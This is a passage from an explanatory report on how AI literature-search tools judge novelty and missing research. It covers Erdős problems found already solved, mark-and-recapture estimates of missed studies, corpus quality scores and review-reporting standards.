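| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's check caught every disguise when it was given the original paper. This suggests that its earlier failures were partly due to its search, although the audit also used a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check also rejected about half of the ideas that researchers later published, so a research system that relied on it would discard many good ideas.

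Even a check that judges perfectly can show only that an idea is absent from the papers it was given. When the pool did not include the original paper, ClaimNov labeled 362 of the 380 disguises "novel". Liu and colleagues count these labels as correct because nothing in the pool matched, but in real use each would be wrong because the idea had already been published.

The audit used fixed pools, so it didn't test searching. Sonnet also wrote the disguises and the new ideas that it later judged, which may have affected the scores. The team had to choose the pass mark for some systems, including ResearchAgent, so those systems' results partly reflect that choice.

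### Published solutions to "open" problems

People make the same mistake when they call a question open because they don't know of an answer. Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 31 October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 as open. The problems and their solutions are scattered across many publications, so "open" sometimes meant only that nobody involved with the site knew of a solution.

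In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial results on ten more. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the site's "solved" column since that October, mostly by finding existing work.

Google DeepMind then ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems listed as open, and Aletheia resolved 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts four and nine. By either count, most of the 13 had been solved before. The lectures add that some of the earlier solutions may have appeared in niche journals or in obscure language.

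An AI system can also solve a problem without knowing that someone else already has. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer check can confirm that such a proof is correct, but not that it is new.

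A community wiki on AI and the Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often this happens. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the wiki lists at least 57 results that AI systems produced with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable literature. For at least 24 others, people found such literature only afterwards. Those 24 are about 30% of the combined total, and the share will rise if people find comparable literature for any of the 57.

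Problem 728 shows how hard it is to establish that a problem has no earlier solution. In January 2026, AI systems solved it, and a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one without success. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concludes that no earlier solution was known but notes that one can't be ruled out. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result a milestone, because in most previous cases an earlier solution had later turned up. Tao then reported that an older paper by Carl Pomerance, though it did not include the solution, contained methods that also solve the problem, as Pomerance showed in a short note.

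AI search can therefore disprove a claim of novelty by finding a single earlier paper, but it can't prove one, even if many searches find nothing.

### Estimating missed studies from two searches

When searches do find studies, the overlap between their results can suggest how many they missed, as it did for Asta's two reports on open access. Ecologists call this method mark and recapture. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) applies it to literature reviews and proposes using it to decide when to stop searching.

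Suppose one search finds 60 relevant trials and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The first search found 40 of the second one's 50 trials, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the trials, the total must be 60/0.8 = 75. Together the two searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so they missed about five. In general:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that this simple version gives no margin of error and fails in extreme cases. If every trial that one search found was also in the other's results, the formula says that nothing is missing. If the two searches share no trials, it gives an infinite total. Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate of the number missed:

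(A only + 1) × (B only + 1) / (found by both − 2)

In the example, this is 21 × 11 / 38, or about six missed trials, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The formula needs at least three shared trials, so it doesn't work for an empty search.

Both versions assume that every trial is equally easy to find and that the two searches' errors are independent. The second assumption fails when both searches use the same index. If both tools search OpenAlex, and it holds only 75 of the 150 trials that exist, neither tool can find the other 75. The estimate of 75 may then be right for OpenAlex, but it is only half of the true total.

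The estimate can be badly wrong even within a complete index. Suppose there are 100 trials, half of them famous and half obscure, and each of two searches finds 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search then finds 50 trials, and on average they share about 41. The formula gives a total of 61, which implies that the searches together missed about two trials. They actually missed 41, nearly all obscure.

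The estimate can also be too high. An English search and a Spanish search may each find trials that the other misses, and the small overlap then inflates the estimated total. But AI tools often share indexes and favour the same well-known papers, so the estimate will more often be too low, and it is safer to treat it as a minimum. A ministry would get a better estimate by comparing an OpenAlex search with a list from another source, such as a trial registry or aid agencies' records.

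### Scoring the corpus

Another approach is to grade the collection of papers before writing from it. PARIS, a system of AI agents that carries out literature reviews, gives the collection a "QualityScore" from 0 to 100. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, base 30% of the score on how the papers cluster by shared references, 25% on citations and the spread of years and journals, 20% on the wording of the abstracts, and 25% on the search and screening process. They state that a collection can score well and still miss relevant studies.

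In a test review of AI chatbots in higher education, the first 79 papers scored 74.6, a grade of B. The accompanying report was more useful than the grade because it showed that only one paper dated from before 2023 and that the corpus lacked nine works that several of its papers cited. After further searches, the corpus had 100 papers, 19 of them from before 2023, and scored 81.9, an A.

Most of the increase came from the clustering measure, partly because the older papers formed small separate groups, which raise that measure. The grade also depended on how the software defined a link between papers. Requiring two shared references instead of three lowered the final score to 74.0, and another standard method lowered it to about 64, a C.

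A second test review shows that the score is a poor measure of missing studies. The system collected only the first five or six results for most of its OpenAlex queries, but the corpus received a B even after Cruz and colleagues corrected an error in the calculation.

The score may even reward bias, because it gives credit for papers with more than 50 citations. Where positive trials get more citations, as they did for antidepressants, a corpus could score higher if it left out trials that found no effect.

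### Reporting what the search covered

Reviewers already have rules for describing their searches. PRISMA 2020 lists 27 items that a systematic review should report, and an extension called PRISMA-S covers searches in more detail. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) argue in *ARISMA* that these standards don't cover when using AI is justified, how to test it, or what to tell readers about it. Their guidance adds rules for each stage of an AI-assisted review.

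People first choose a small set of papers that the search must find. A language model can suggest synonyms, but a person edits the query and a specialist reviews it. The team then checks whether the search finds the chosen papers and fixes the search if it doesn't. They also record the databases, the dates, the final query and everything the AI contributed.

A must-find set is a sensible test, but a small one can't establish high recall. If a search finds all ten papers in a set, its true recall could be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that recall, a study that had a 50% chance of existing before the search still has a 21% chance after the search finds nothing. Recall may be even lower, because the papers people already know about are probably easier to find.

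Moghaddam and Alipour refined the guidance with 21 researchers and information specialists, but that exercise didn't test whether reviews that follow it miss fewer studies. Cochrane and three other evidence organisations have issued a joint statement on AI. Cruz and colleagues cite it for the principle that people must remain accountable for important decisions.

An assistant answering an ordinary question can't carry out a full review, but it can report most of the same facts. It can also test a query that found nothing by trying it on a closely related question. There may be no must-find papers on payments to grandmothers, but the system can replace "grandmothers" with "mothers" and check whether the query finds trials that reviewers already know. If it misses them, the original empty result is little evidence that no research on grandmothers exists.

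An honest answer to the ministry might read: "I found no trial of cash transfers paid to grandmothers. I searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex on 5 December 2026, in English and Spanish, and read the 200 closest results. A matching search for payments to mothers found nine of ten known trials. I did not search government reports or trial registries, so there may be a trial that my search could not find."
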